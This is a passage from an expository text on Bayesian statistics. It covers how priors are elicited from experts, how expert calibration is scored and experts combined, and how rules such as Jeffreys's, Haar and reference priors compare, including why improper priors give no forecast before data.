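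The subtraction makes the prior sensitive to small changes in the expert's answers. If the expert had said 8.5 to 11.5, the standard deviation of the prior would have been 0.97 instead of 2.2. If the expert had said 9 to 11, the total variance would have been 2.2, less than the variance of the measurement error, and no prior would fit. Garthwaite and Dickey (1990), in *Elicitation of Prior Distributions For Variable-Selection Problems in Regression*, reduce the problem by asking about the average of many observations, which has almost no random error.

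In more complicated models, the prior cannot be found by subtraction. *Flexible Prior Elicitation via the Prior Predictive Distribution* (Hartmann, Agiashvili and colleagues, 2020) uses the model's prior predictive distribution to convert judgements about outcomes into a prior automatically. For regression, *Translating predictive distributions into informative priors* (2023) recommends asking for a few quantiles of the outcome at each of several fixed settings of the explanatory variables. In a method by Casement and Kahle, described in *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation* (2026), the expert chooses among graphs of hypothetical future samples.

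### Probabilities for competing models

Garthwaite and Dickey tried their method with an industrial chemist who wanted to make a chloride compound with as little waste as possible. The chemist was sure that four factors affected the waste and unsure about three more: the temperature of the input gases, the pressure and the back-mix temperature. Each subset of the three doubtful factors defines a regression model, so there were eight models.

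The chemist did not have to assign eight probabilities. He gave the input temperature a probability of 0.2 of having an effect, and the pressure and the back-mix temperature 0.1 each. He added that if the input temperature mattered, the probability for the back-mix temperature would rise to 0.2, and that learning about the pressure would not change his opinion of the other two. The probability that both temperatures matter is then 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, which leaves 0.16 for the input temperature alone, 0.06 for the back-mix temperature alone and 0.74 for neither. Multiplying by 0.9 or 0.1 for the pressure gives all eight models:

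| Temperatures that matter | Pressure does not matter | Pressure matters |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.666 | 0.074 |
| Input only | 0.144 | 0.016 |
| Back-mix only | 0.054 | 0.006 |
| Both | 0.036 | 0.004 |

If the analyst had assumed that the three factors were independent, the probability that both temperatures matter would have been half as large. A uniform prior over the eight models would give each model a probability of 0.125 and each doubtful factor a 0.5 probability of mattering, far from what the chemist believed.

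The coefficients within each model are harder to elicit. The natural question begins "Suppose that all seven factors matter", but the chemist gave that a probability of 0.004, and people find it hard to reason from a premise they think almost impossible. If the question doesn't specify which factors matter, the chemist's forecast is a mixture over the eight models, and we can learn little about any one of them from its quartiles.

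Garthwaite and Dickey found settings of the factors at which the mixture disappears. For a single doubtful factor x, the average response can be written as a + b(x − x₀), where x₀ is the setting at which the expert is surest of the response. With a normal prior, the expert's opinions about a and b are then independent, because any correlation between them would make the expert surer of the response at some other setting. Learning that b is zero would therefore not change the expert's opinion about a, so the forecast at x₀ is the same whether or not the factor matters. This assumes that the smaller model's prior is the larger model's prior with b fixed at zero. The program asked the chemist for such settings and for the median and quartiles of the average response at each. For each doubtful factor in turn, it asked the chemist to suppose that the factor had an effect.

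The result was a mean for each of the eight coefficients (seven factors and a constant) and an eight-by-eight matrix describing their uncertainty. The chemist thought the means represented his opinions quite well, but the matrix meant little to him. An expert can check such a matrix only by looking at what it implies about data.

Data can also help check a person's model probabilities. For example, the four readings from the laboratory's balance gave a Bayes factor of 2.2 in favour of a bias. If a person accepts the same prior for the size of the bias and says that these readings would leave them exactly undecided, their prior odds for a bias must have been 1 to 2.2, a probability of 0.31. If they had claimed a prior probability of one half, the analyst can show them the conflict.

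### Variables that nobody recorded

If some values of an explanatory variable are missing, the analyst needs a distribution for that variable and for its relation to the others. Imagine a survey in which everyone reports their height and some people leave out their weight. An expert judges that heights have median 170 cm and quartiles 163 and 177, and that weights have median 70 kg and quartiles 62 and 78. The analyst then asks for the median weight of people who are 177 cm tall, and the expert says 74 kg. If height and weight are jointly normal, the correlation is the shift in the median divided by the distance from the median to the upper quartile:

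(74 − 70)/(78 − 70) = 0.5.

A correlation of 0.5 implies that, of two people drawn at random, the taller is also the heavier with probability 2/3. The analyst can ask the expert whether that seems right. If the expert accepts it, the missing weight of a person 177 cm tall has a median of 74 kg, and the middle half of its distribution runs from about 67 to 81 kg. Without the judgement about dependence, the middle half would run from 62 to 78 kg, whatever the person's height.

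Suppose the expert also thinks that heavy people are more likely to leave the question blank. If nonrespondents typically weigh 5 kg more than respondents of the same height, whose median weight is 74 kg, the median for the missing weight becomes 79 kg. Analysts cannot use the reported weights to check the 5 kg difference. Mikkola and colleagues mention such unverifiable parameters as a case in which analysts prefer elicitation to priors based on data.

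The number of judgements grows quickly with the number of variables, and ten variables have 45 correlations. Answers that seem sensible separately may be impossible together. For example, if A and B have correlation 0.9, and B and C have correlation 0.9, the correlation between A and C cannot be below 0.62. Garthwaite and Dickey's program checks for this kind of conflict after each doubtful factor, and in their experience the answers always passed. In *Building on Foundations* (2021), an interview, the risk analyst Roger Cooke says researchers worked out how to elicit dependence during nuclear safety studies in the 1990s. O'Hagan still regards joint distributions as a challenge for all the leading procedures.

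### How accurate experts are

Garthwaite, Kadane and O'Hagan call an elicitation successful if it faithfully represents the person's opinion, whether or not that opinion is true. Anyone who relies on the prior also wants the opinion to match the world, and researchers can test this with questions whose answers they know. People are calibrated if, for instance, their 95 per cent ranges contain the true value 95 per cent of the time. In studies that O'Hagan reviews, these ranges contained the true value less often, in some cases only about 65 per cent of the time. Part of the gap may come from researchers choosing questions because the answers are surprising.

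The largest body of evidence from working experts comes from Cooke's method, the Classical Model. Before judging the quantities of interest, the experts answer "seed" questions from their own field whose answers the analyst knows. For each question, they usually give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. If an expert is calibrated, about 5 per cent of the true values should fall below the 5th percentile, 45 per cent in each of the two middle ranges, and 5 per cent above the 95th. The calibration score is the probability that a calibrated expert would deviate from these proportions at least as much as the expert being scored did. With ten seed questions and misses both above and below the ranges, an expert whose 90 per cent ranges miss three true values still scores about 0.3, while one who misses five scores about 0.01.

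*Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) covers 49 studies on subjects from volcanoes to food prices after Brexit. Only 133 of the 516 experts had calibration scores above 0.05, the conventional threshold for rejecting the hypothesis that an expert is calibrated. The best and worst scores on a panel generally differed by a factor of 10,000 or more.

Some of the failures may not be the experts' fault. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, points out that the test treats the seed questions as independent, although they often concern the same indicator in several regions or years. If that indicator behaves unusually, a calibrated expert misses many questions at once. In simulations with related questions, the test rejected up to 68 per cent of calibrated experts instead of the intended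 5 per cent. Calleo also estimated that the 18 to 21 questions in three real studies, of political violence, terrorism and oil markets, gave only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. A correction would therefore let more of the 516 experts pass, though Calleo found that whether a particular expert passes depends on how the analyst models the dependence.

Knowledge of the subject does help. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports an experiment by Cooke and Goossens in which teachers at a technical training institution did significantly better than their students on technical questions, in both calibration and the precision of their answers. The two groups did not differ significantly on general knowledge.

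### Combining several experts

When experts disagree, the analyst can average their distributions or ask them to agree on one. Cooke's method takes a weighted average. Each expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score times a measure of how narrow their distributions are, and experts whose calibration is below a cut-off get no weight. In O'Hagan's procedure, SHELF, the experts meet, explain their private judgements, and agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing them. In the probabilistic Delphi method, experts answer in several rounds and see anonymous summaries of the other answers between rounds, and the analyst averages the final distributions. Discussion lets experts share evidence, but a senior or forceful person can dominate it, and a group that seeks agreement tends to become overconfident.

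Averaging experts' quantiles instead of their distributions is a common mistake. Cooke and colleagues give the example of one expert whose 90 per cent range is 0 to 1 and another whose range is 10 to 11. Averaging the end points gives 5 to 6, a narrow range that both experts consider very improbable. Averaging the distributions keeps both original ranges plausible.

Cooke and colleagues tested whether performance weights do better than equal weights by computing the weights from 80 per cent of the seed questions and scoring the combined distributions on the rest. Performance weights had the higher combined score, calibration times narrowness, in 42 of the 49 studies. Their advantage came from narrower distributions, since their average calibration score was lower, 0.43 against 0.54. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* objects that an earlier comparison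 used the same questions to set the weights and to test them, a problem this test avoids by holding back some of the questions. The paper's other objection still applies, because the combined score is the same product that Cooke's method uses to set the weights.

A comparison using a different measure also favours treating the experts unequally. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) uses 45 older studies with more than 7,000 elicited distributions, and scores each method by the logarithm of the density it gave to the true value, which is a proper scoring rule. The paper's own method of merging the experts' distributions beat equal weights with probability 0.999 and a single expert with probability 0.9999. It beat Cooke's weights with probability only 0.66, so the data hardly distinguish those two methods.

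Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the differences between experts are just luck. They shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times, so that each imaginary expert gave a random mixture of the real experts' answers. The real panel's average calibration score was in the top 5 per cent of the shuffled scores in 20 studies, when luck alone would put it there in two or three. This is strong evidence that some experts are consistently better on the questions asked, but it is weaker evidence of general skill when questions are related, because an expert who was right about one shared cause would do well on all of them. Calleo found that related questions can also change the experts' weights. If they reduce the information in the seed questions by between a fifth and a half, more than 5 per cent of the total weight moves between experts in 29 to 44 per cent of 45 published studies.

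None of these comparisons tests the forecasts that the experts were hired to make, because the true values rarely become known. O'Hagan concludes that nobody can yet say which leading procedure is most accurate.

An average of several people's distributions also need not change with evidence as one person's beliefs would. The two people who began with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/10 that the balance was biased ended at 0.69 and 0.20, which average 0.44. If their probabilities are averaged before the readings instead, the average is 0.30, and the readings raise it to 0.49. Savage accepted averaging as a practical device, with the people using the advice choosing the weights by their own judgement, and suggested that they might include their own opinion in the average.

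## Rules that produce priors, and why the total is often infinite

Elicitation takes time and a willing expert, and readers who distrust the expert may also distrust the prior. Yang and Berger add in *A Catalog of Noninformative Priors* that the analyst often fills in whatever the expert left unspecified with a convenient shape that may not suit the problem. Many analysts therefore use a rule that computes the prior from the model, meaning the distribution of the data for each value of the parameter.

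The main rules are assigning equal probabilities, Jeffreys's rule, the Haar priors and Bernardo's reference prior. Three unknowns are enough to compare them: the bias θ of the laboratory's balance when the variance of its random error is known, the standard deviation σ of that error, and the proportion p of faulty weights in a large batch.

### Equal probabilities

The oldest rule, which Savage criticised with his urn, gives equal probabilities to possibilities that nothing distinguishes. Its name, the principle of insufficient reason, goes back to Laplace. The probabilities it gives depend on how we divide up the possibilities. Kass and Wasserman think this rarely causes trouble in practice, because scientists can judge which division makes sense for their problem. But the prior then depends on their judgement.

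For a continuous unknown, the rule gives a constant density. The prior for the bias is p(θ) = c on the whole line, the prior for σ is constant over the positive numbers, and the prior for p is constant from 0 to 1. Bayes used the last of these in 1763. According to the historian of statistics Stephen Stigler, Bayes justified it by what it implies about the data. For example, if an inspector tests 12 weights, every number of faulty ones from 0 to 12 has the same probability, 1/13.

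A density that is constant for one quantity is usually not constant for a function of it. *Objective Priors* (Ghosh, 2011) shows this with the standard deviation and the variance. Suppose σ lies between 0 and 2 mg. If σ has a constant density, the probability that it is below 1 mg is 1/2. If the variance has a constant density from 0 to 4 mg², that probability is 1/4. Someone who knows nothing about σ also knows nothing about σ², so a rule that gives every unknown quantity a constant density assigns two different probabilities to the same event.

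### Jeffreys's rule

Jeffreys at first chose a prior according to the range of the parameter. He kept the constant density for parameters that can take any real value or lie in a bounded interval, and used 1/σ for a parameter σ that must be positive. The density 1/σ is equivalent to a constant density for log σ. Since log σ² is 2 log σ, the same rule applied to the variance gives the same prior. Robert, Chopin and Rousseau (2008), in *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited*, explain that powers mattered to a physicist because some experiments measured the charge of the electron, e, and others e². Transformations other than powers still led to contradictions.

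In 1946 Jeffreys published a general rule that removes them. It uses the Fisher information, which measures how sharply an experiment distinguishes a parameter value from its neighbours:

I(θ) = −E[d² log p(y | θ) / dθ²].

Here E is the average over all the data sets that the experiment could produce if θ were the true value. In large samples, 1/√I(θ) is approximately the standard error of a good estimate. With ∝ meaning "proportional to", the rule is

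p(θ) ∝ √I(θ), or p(θ) ∝ √det I(θ) when θ consists of several parameters and I(θ) is a matrix.

For n readings of the balance with error variance 1, the second derivative of the log-likelihood is −n whatever the bias is, so the information is n and the prior for the bias is constant. For the standard deviation, the information is 2n/σ², so the prior is proportional to 1/σ. For the proportion p of faulty weights, when n are tested, the information is n/(p(1 − p)), so the prior is proportional to p^(−1/2) (1 − p)^(−1/2).

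The rule gives consistent answers however we describe the parameter. If φ is a smooth one-to-one function of θ, then I(φ) = I(θ) × (dθ/dφ)². Taking square roots gives √I(φ) = √I(θ) × |dθ/dφ|, which is the standard formula for converting a density from θ to φ. Applying the rule to the variance therefore gives the same prior as applying it to the standard deviation and then converting.

Jeffreys gave little justification beyond this invariance. Robert Kass later gave a geometric one. The distance between two parameter values depends on how easily one can tell them apart using data, and the prior gives equal mass to equal distances. With 100 tested weights, the standard error of the estimated proportion is 0.05 if p is 0.5 and 0.03 if p is 0.1. A small difference in p is therefore easier to detect near 0.1 than near 0.5, so the prior density is 5/3 as high at 0.1 as at 0.5. As a result, Jeffreys's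 prior gives a 20 per cent probability that p is below 0.1, whereas the uniform prior gives 10 per cent.

The rule works less well with several parameters. If the bias and the standard deviation σ are both unknown, it gives 1/σ², whereas multiplying the two separate priors gives 1/σ. Jeffreys rejected 1/σ² because the general rule does badly when there are many unknown means. Suppose the laboratory weighs k different objects twice each to estimate the balance's σ. The general rule gives 1/σ^(k+1), because every unknown mass adds another factor of 1/σ and so favours smaller values of σ. By Kass and Wasserman's formulas, the posterior mean of σ² then approaches half the true variance as the number of objects grows. With the prior 1/σ, it approaches the true variance. Jeffreys therefore recommended treating means and other location parameters separately from the rest, which overrides his general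 rule.

### Haar priors

Another way to derive a prior starts from symmetry. Suppose one technician records a reading and a second records the same reading plus a fixed amount a. Both have normal data with variance 1 and an unknown mean, so a rule that uses only the model must give both the same prior π. But the second technician's mean is the first's plus a, so the two priors agree only if

π(θ) = π(θ + a) for every a.

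Only a constant satisfies this. For a standard deviation, the corresponding change is a change of units. Consonni, Fouskakis and colleagues (2018), in *Prior Distributions for Objective Bayesian Analysis*, use the example of a price in dollars or yen. If one unit is worth c of the other, the condition is π(σ) = c π(cσ) for every positive c. Setting σ = 1 gives π(c) = π(1)/c, so the prior must be proportional to 1/σ.

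These are examples of Haar priors. When the mean θ and the standard deviation σ are both unknown, there are two Haar priors. The left Haar prior, 1/σ², does not change if we shift the data and change their units, and Jeffreys's general rule gives the same prior. The right Haar prior, 1/σ, does not change if we describe the distribution by a different reference point, such as its upper quartile, θ + 0.674σ, instead of its mean. Symmetry alone does not settle which to use, because Bayes' theorem only needs a prior up to a constant factor, and either operation only multiplies a power of σ by a constant.

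When the error variance is unknown, statisticians generally prefer the right Haar prior, 1/σ, because its posteriors perform better. For the four balance readings, 0.2, 1.4, 0.7 and 1.7, it gives a 95 per cent interval for the bias from −0.08 to 2.08, the same interval that a non-Bayesian statistician would report. Intervals calculated this way contain the true bias in 95 per cent of repeated experiments. The prior 1/σ² gives a shorter interval, from 0.18 to 1.82, but such intervals contain the true bias only about 90 per cent of the time.

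The symmetry argument gives no prior for the proportion of faulty weights, because a binomial count is no longer binomial after we add a constant to it or multiply it by a constant.

### Bernardo's reference prior

In 1979 José Bernardo proposed choosing the prior under which the data are expected to add the most information. The information added is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior, which is log[p(θ | y)/p(θ)] averaged over the posterior. Its expected value before the experiment, K, is small for a person who already knows a great deal, because they have little left to learn. Some authors call every rule-based prior a reference prior, but the name usually refers to Bernardo's.

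For a fixed number of observations, the solution usually puts all its mass on a few separate points, which nobody would take for a state of ignorance. Bernardo therefore let the number of observations, n, grow without limit. Ghosh derives the result from the fact that the posterior is then nearly normal. If I(θ) is the information in one observation,

K ≈ ½ log(n/2πe) + ∫ p(θ) log[√I(θ)/p(θ)] dθ.

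The first term does not depend on the prior, and the second is largest when p(θ) is proportional to √I(θ), which is Jeffreys's prior. The reference prior therefore equals Jeffreys's for each of the three unknowns. When the integral over the whole range is infinite, the analyst does the calculation on a bounded range and then widens the range. Bernardo's method also works in some cases where Jeffreys's rule does not apply. For example, if the data are uniform between 0 and an unknown upper limit θ, the reference prior is 1/θ.

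With several parameters, the analyst must decide which one is of interest. The method first finds a prior for the other parameters with that one held fixed, averages over them, and then finds a prior for the parameter of interest. For a normal distribution with unknown mean θ and standard deviation σ, the result is 1/σ if the parameter of interest is θ or σ. If it is their ratio, φ = θ/σ, the result is a different distribution, whose prior in terms of φ and σ is proportional to 1/(σ√(2 + φ²)). Bernardo defended this dependence on the parameter of interest in a published dialogue, *Non-informative priors do not exist* (Bernardo, Irony and Singpurwalla, 1997). The statistician Philip Dawid objected in the discussion that answers to different questions about the same parameters then need not follow from any single joint distribution. Bernardo replied that each prior belongs to a separate analysis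 of how sensitive a conclusion is to prior opinion.

| Rule | Mean θ, with σ known | Standard deviation σ, with θ known | Proportion p, with a fixed number of trials | θ and σ both unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | constant | constant | constant | constant |
| Jeffreys's general rule | constant | 1/σ | p^(−1/2) (1 − p)^(−1/2) | 1/σ² |
| Right Haar prior | constant | 1/σ | none | 1/σ |
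| Reference prior | constant | 1/σ | p^(−1/2) (1 − p)^(−1/2) | 1/σ if θ or σ is of interest |

### Why the total is infinite

Only the priors for the proportion have a finite total. For the mean, the infinite total follows from symmetry. If a prior on the real line is unchanged by shifts, the interval from 0 to 1 has the same mass m as the interval from 1 to 2, the interval from 2 to 3, and so on in both directions. There are infinitely many such intervals, so the total is infinite if m is positive and zero if m is zero, but never 1. A shift-invariant prior can have a total of 1 only if it is not countably additive, like the uniform distribution over the integers that Savage's axioms allow.

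The same argument applies to σ, with doublings in place of shifts. The prior 1/σ gives the range from a to b a mass of ln(b/a), so every doubling has mass ln 2, or about 0.69, whether it runs from ¼ to ½ mg, from 1 to 2 mg or from 4 to 8 mg. There are infinitely many doublings in each direction, so the mass is infinite both towards zero and towards infinity.

Jeffreys considered it an advantage that 1/σ has infinite mass both below and above any positive value of σ. A constant density has finite mass below 1 mg and infinite mass above it, as if the analyst were sure that σ exceeds 1 mg, and the same is true for any other value. Every power of σ except 1/σ has this defect at one end. Jeffreys suggested using ∞ instead of 1 to represent certainty. He accepted that every finite range of σ then has probability zero, since zero probability does not mean impossibility. Robert and colleagues consider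 this a mistake, because treating an infinite mass as a probability leads to paradoxes. Because its total mass is infinite, the prior also gives no forecast of the first reading.

Jeffreys's prior for the proportion, by contrast, has a finite total. Its density rises without limit as p approaches 0 or 1, but the area under p^(−1/2) (1 − p)^(−1/2) is π, so dividing by π gives a proper distribution, Beta(1/2, 1/2). In general, the beta distribution Beta(a, b) has a density proportional to p^(a−1) (1 − p)^(b−1) and mean a/(a + b).

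Kass's geometric interpretation explains the difference by treating the total mass of Jeffreys's prior as the length of the parameter's range, measured by how well the data can distinguish values. With 100 tested weights, the range of p from 0 to 1 is about 31 standard errors long. The range of possible biases is infinitely long, however many readings the laboratory takes.

Whether the range is bounded in the ordinary sense does not determine whether the prior is proper. Bernardo and colleagues give the example of the ratio of two proportions in a population with several categories, which can be any positive number but has a proper reference prior. They also point out that physical quantities have limits. A balance cannot have a bias larger than its capacity, so an analyst could reasonably use a proper uniform prior from −c to c. The estimate of the bias hardly depends on c when c is large,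 but the odds between a bias and no bias do, and no rule determines its value.

### Three faulty weights in twelve

Suppose one inspector decides to test 12 weights and finds 3 faulty. Another decides to test weights until the third faulty one turns up, which happens on the twelfth test. If each weight is faulty with probability p, the probability of the first inspector's result is 220 p³(1 − p)⁹. For the second it is 55 p³(1 − p)⁹, because the last weight must be faulty. The two likelihoods differ only by a factor of 4, which cancels in Bayes' theorem, so inspectors with the same prior reach the same posterior.

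Jeffreys's rule gives them different priors. Each test contributes information 1/(p(1 − p)). The first inspector makes 12 tests whatever p is, and gets the prior Beta(1/2, 1/2). The second expects to make 3/p tests, so the information is 3/(p²(1 − p)) and the prior is

p(p) ∝ p^(−1) (1 − p)^(−1/2).

This prior is improper even though p lies between 0 and 1. If faults are rare, the second inspector will make many tests, which makes small proportions easier to tell apart, and the rule gives them more mass. The area under the curve near zero is infinite. Multiplying each prior by p³(1 − p)⁹ gives the posteriors:

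| Plan | Prior | Posterior | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 12 weights | Beta(1/2, 1/2), proper | Beta(3.5, 9.5) | 0.269 |
| Stop at the third faulty weight | p^(−1) (1 − p)^(−1/2), improper | Beta(3, 9.5) | 0.240 |

The difference is about a quarter of the posterior standard deviation, so it would rarely change a decision. But it violates the likelihood principle, under which two experiments with proportional likelihoods should lead to the same conclusions about the parameter. A Bayesian whose prior does not depend on the experiment satisfies this principle automatically. Jeffreys's rule breaks it because the Fisher information is an average over all the results the experiment could have produced, including those that did not occur. Bernardo's prior has the same problem.

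Dennis Lindley, who attended Jeffreys's Cambridge lectures in the 1940s, calls this an error that Jeffreys might have recognised (*Comment on "Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited"*, 2009). He points out that Jeffreys criticised ordinary significance tests for depending on results that had not occurred, yet his own rule does much the same. If the proportion of faulty weights is a fact about the batch, ignorance of it should not depend on how someone plans to study it. In their *Rejoinder* (2009), Robert and colleagues agree that the point is crucial and say their own analysis missed it.

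The rule can also make the answer depend on the order of the data. Suppose an inspector finds 3 faulty weights among 12, then keeps testing until another faulty one turns up, which takes 4 more tests. If the inspector applies the rule to the first experiment and then updates on the second, the posterior is Beta(4.5, 12.5). If the experiments happen in the reverse order, it is Beta(4, 12.5). With any fixed prior, the order would make no difference.

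Bernardo replies that a rule-based prior does not describe anyone's beliefs. The posterior shows what we could conclude from these data if our prior knowledge were so slight that the data from this experiment dominated it. That condition depends on the experiment, so the prior may change when the experiment does. On this view, a scientist with real information should also report a personal posterior, and comparing the two shows how much the scientist's opinion matters. Kass and Wasserman mention another defence, that the choice of plan may reveal what the experimenter knew. For example, someone who expects faults to be rare may choose to wait for the third one. But this would justify only a prior that reflects what the experimenter knew, and Jeffreys's formula does not use that knowledge.

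Bernardo's reply is consistent, but it limits what an analyst can do with the posterior. Bernardo says that he would not always be prepared to bet according to such a distribution. An analyst who uses it as the prior for the next experiment also meets the problem of order. Lindley pressed this point in the 1997 discussion, arguing that scientists reach firm conclusions by combining the results of successive experiments. Bernardo doubted that one would always want to use the last posterior as the next prior, since too much may have changed in between. That doubt is reasonable if the experiments are years apart, but not if the inspector tests 12 weights in the morning and 4 in the afternoon.

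### From the one correct prior to a convention

In the first edition of *Scientific Inference* (1931), Jeffreys wrote that a proposition has "one and only one probability" on given data, and that anyone who assigns a different one "is simply wrong". The first edition of *Theory of Probability* (1939) contains a similar passage. Jeffreys was not yet asking what to conclude under a hypothetical state of knowledge, and Savage had good reason to class his position as a necessary view of probability.

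Kass and Wasserman trace how Jeffreys moved away from the idea of one and only one probability. By 1955 he allowed that there might be many equally good methods of choosing a prior, and that scientists could then settle on one by international agreement, as they do for units of measurement. In later editions of *Theory of Probability*, he suggests that "in a different world" the International Research Council would decide. The 1957 edition of *Scientific Inference* omits the passage that stated his earlier view.

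Jeffreys gave up the claim that logic fixes a single answer, but he still believed that an investigator can be in an initial state of ignorance, and that hypotheses then deserve equal probabilities unless there is a definite reason to prefer one. He also continued to look for the best rule in each case. When Savage remarked that it had proved "impossible to give a precise definition of the tempting expression 'know nothing'", Jeffreys replied in 1963, "but who needs a definition?" Kass and Wasserman take his reply to mean that conventional rules are enough, without a formal definition of ignorance.

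A convention does not need to be uniquely correct, but people have to agree on it. Kass and Wasserman compare rule-based priors to the default settings of a computer program, and suggest cataloguing them for different models. Yang and Berger compiled such a catalogue, which lists four priors for a single binomial proportion: the uniform, Jeffreys's, one by Arnold Zellner based on an information measure, and one proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), which Jeffreys had dismissed as too extreme. If 3 of 12 weights are faulty, the four posterior means run from 0.25 to 0.29. Jeffreys held that an ordinary change of prior has about as much effect as one extra observation, so this spread would not have troubled him. That is a fair defence when estimating one parameter from plenty of data, but it does not cover samples as small as a single reading, or models with almost as many parameters as observations.

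## Why an improper prior gives no prediction before data

Jeffreys's defence, that a change of prior has about as much effect as one extra observation, assumes that the analyst already has some observations. Before the first one, the analyst has only the prior, and a flat prior, unlike a proper one, gives no forecast.

### The first reading

A single reading y of the balance is normal with mean θ and variance 1. Let the prior on the bias be p(θ) = 1 for every real θ. The prior predictive density is then

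p(y) = ∫ (1/√(2π)) exp(−(y − θ)²/2) × 1 dθ = 1.

In this integral, y is fixed and θ varies, so the curve is a normal density centered at y, and the area under it is 1. The predictive density is therefore 1 at every y, and its total over all possible readings is infinite. The prior p(θ) = c gives a density of c at every y, so the total is still infinite.

The probability that the reading will be below 5 should be the mass below 5 divided by the total mass, but both are infinite. Using a uniform prior on a long finite range and then lengthening the range doesn't give a single answer, because the limit depends on how the range grows. If the range runs from −K to K, the probability approaches 1/2 as K grows. If it runs from −K to 2K, the probability approaches 1/3, and if it runs from −K to K², it approaches 0. All three ranges end up covering the whole line, and the flat prior gives no reason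 to choose one over the others.

An improper prior can still give probabilities within a bounded range, but someone has to supply the bounds. Given that the reading will be between 0 and 10, the probability that it is below 5 is 1/2, because the range from 0 to 5 has mass 5 and the range from 0 to 10 has mass 10.

A finitely additive distribution, which Savage's axioms allow, does not help much either. Kass and Wasserman describe one that is the limit of uniform distributions from −n to n as n grows. It has total mass 1, but it gives probability 1/2 both to a reading below 5 and to a reading below 1,000,000. A reading between 5 and 1,000,000 therefore has probability zero, which makes the distribution unusable as a forecast.

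### The joint model

The joint distribution of the bias and the reading fails in the same way. With the flat prior, the product of prior and likelihood is

p(θ, y) = (1/√(2π)) exp(−(y − θ)²/2).

The product of the flat prior and the likelihood, plotted over the plane of θ and y, is an endless ridge of constant height along the line y = θ. A slice at a fixed θ is the distribution of the data, and a slice at a fixed y is the posterior. Each slice has area 1. Estimation works because it needs only the slice at the observed y. The volume under the whole ridge is infinite, so the product is not a probability distribution, and Kass and Wasserman warn that the rules of probability need not hold for it. Some of the resulting paradoxes appear even in the posterior.

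In practice, nobody can simulate from the model before seeing data. Clyde and George's random process stops as soon as it has to draw a parameter from a flat prior. No computer can draw a number uniformly from the whole line, because for any limit L, the number would have to lie beyond L with probability 1. Without a value for the bias, nobody can simulate readings, so the model gives no distribution for a reading that the technician loses before anyone takes another. It also gives no distribution for a missing explanatory variable whose own mean has a flat prior. If one model in a comparison has an improper prior on a parameter that the others lack, the Bayes factor contains the arbitrary constant c.

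### How readings restore the forecast

Suppose the first reading is 3. The posterior for θ is normal with mean 3 and variance 1, and the random error adds another 1 to the variance of the next reading, z, so

z given y = 3 is normal with mean 3 and variance 2.

The probability that the next reading is below 5 is now 0.92. After n readings with average ȳ, the forecast is normal with mean ȳ and variance 1 + 1/n. The laboratory's four readings give a mean of 1.0 and a variance of 1.25. The proper prior used earlier gave a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 1.2. The two forecasts are close after four readings, but before the first reading only the proper prior gave a forecast.

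If the standard deviation σ is also unknown and the prior is 1/σ, one reading is not enough. Averaging the likelihood of a single reading over the flat prior on θ gives 1 for every σ, so the posterior for σ is still proportional to 1/σ, with infinite mass. This makes sense, since one reading contains no information about how much readings vary. After two readings, y₁ and y₂, the posterior for σ is

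p(σ | y₁, y₂) ∝ σ⁻² exp(−(y₁ − y₂)²/(4σ²)).

The area under this curve is finite if the readings differ. If they are equal, the exponential factor is 1 and the area near σ = 0 is infinite. In theory two continuous measurements are never equal, but a balance whose display rounds to 0.1 mg can easily show the same number twice.

With n readings that are not all equal, let s be their sample standard deviation. The forecast for the next reading is then

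(z − ȳ) / (s√(1 + 1/n)) has a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom.

The t distribution looks like a normal distribution with heavier tails, which become lighter as the degrees of freedom increase. Two readings give only one degree of freedom, so the forecast is a Cauchy distribution centred halfway between them, with scale (√3/2)|y₁ − y₂|. It gives probability 1/3 to the third reading falling between the first two, which is right for someone who knows nothing else, because each of the three readings is equally likely to be the middle one.

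A proper forecast can still be poor. The laboratory's first two readings, 0.2 and 1.4, give a 95 per cent range for the third of −12.4 to 14.0 mg. This forecast is a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are too heavy for it to have a mean. The forecast has a mean once there are three readings and a variance once there are four. After all four readings, the 95 per cent range for the next is −1.4 to 3.4 mg.

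### How much data is enough

In all these cases, the forecast became proper at the same moment as the posterior. This follows from adding up the forecast over all possible values of z:

∫ p(z | y) dz = ∫ [∫ p(z | θ) dz] p(θ | y) dθ = ∫ p(θ | y) dθ.

For any given θ, the distribution of the data integrates to 1, so the forecast has the same total mass as the posterior. Under an improper prior, an unseen quantity therefore has a probability distribution only once the data have made the posterior proper for the parameters that quantity depends on.

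Suppose the laboratory weighs two objects, A and B, whose masses have flat priors. If σ is known, one reading of A is enough to forecast the next reading of A, but not to forecast B. If σ is unknown, the laboratory needs two different readings of A to forecast the next one. After that, a single reading of B is enough to forecast B, because the readings of A already provide information about σ. A straight line with flat priors on its intercept and slope gives no forecast at a new setting until there are readings at two different settings.

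In 1965, Melvin Novick and W. J. Hall based a rule for choosing priors on this idea. As Kass and Wasserman describe it, the prior should be improper, but a "minimum necessary sample" should make the posterior proper. For the proportion p of faulty weights, the rule gives the prior 1/(p(1 − p)), and the necessary sample is one faulty weight and one good one. The posterior is then uniform, and the next weight is faulty with probability 1/2.

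An inspector who uses this prior and finds 12 good weights in a row still has an improper posterior, with infinite mass near p = 0. Dividing the finite mass for a faulty weight by the infinite total gives a probability of exactly zero that the thirteenth weight is faulty, but 12 good weights do not justify that certainty. Jeffreys's proper prior, Beta(1/2, 1/2), gives 3.8 per cent. The number of observations alone therefore does not show whether a forecast is available. An inspector who tests until finding a third faulty weight also starts with infinite mass near zero, but that plan guarantees the faulty weights that remove it.

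### Checking a model before and after fitting it

*Robustness, model checking and latent Gaussian models* (2023) recounts that in 1980 the statistician George Box proposed checking a Bayesian model by comparing the observed data with the model's prior predictive distribution. If the data would be very surprising under that distribution, something in the prior or the likelihood is probably wrong. *Bayesian Workflow* (Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues, 2020) lists such checks among the steps to take before fitting a model. *Prior predictive checks*, in the guide to Stan, a widely used program for Bayesian computation, describes drawing parameters from the prior, simulating data from them, and repeating.

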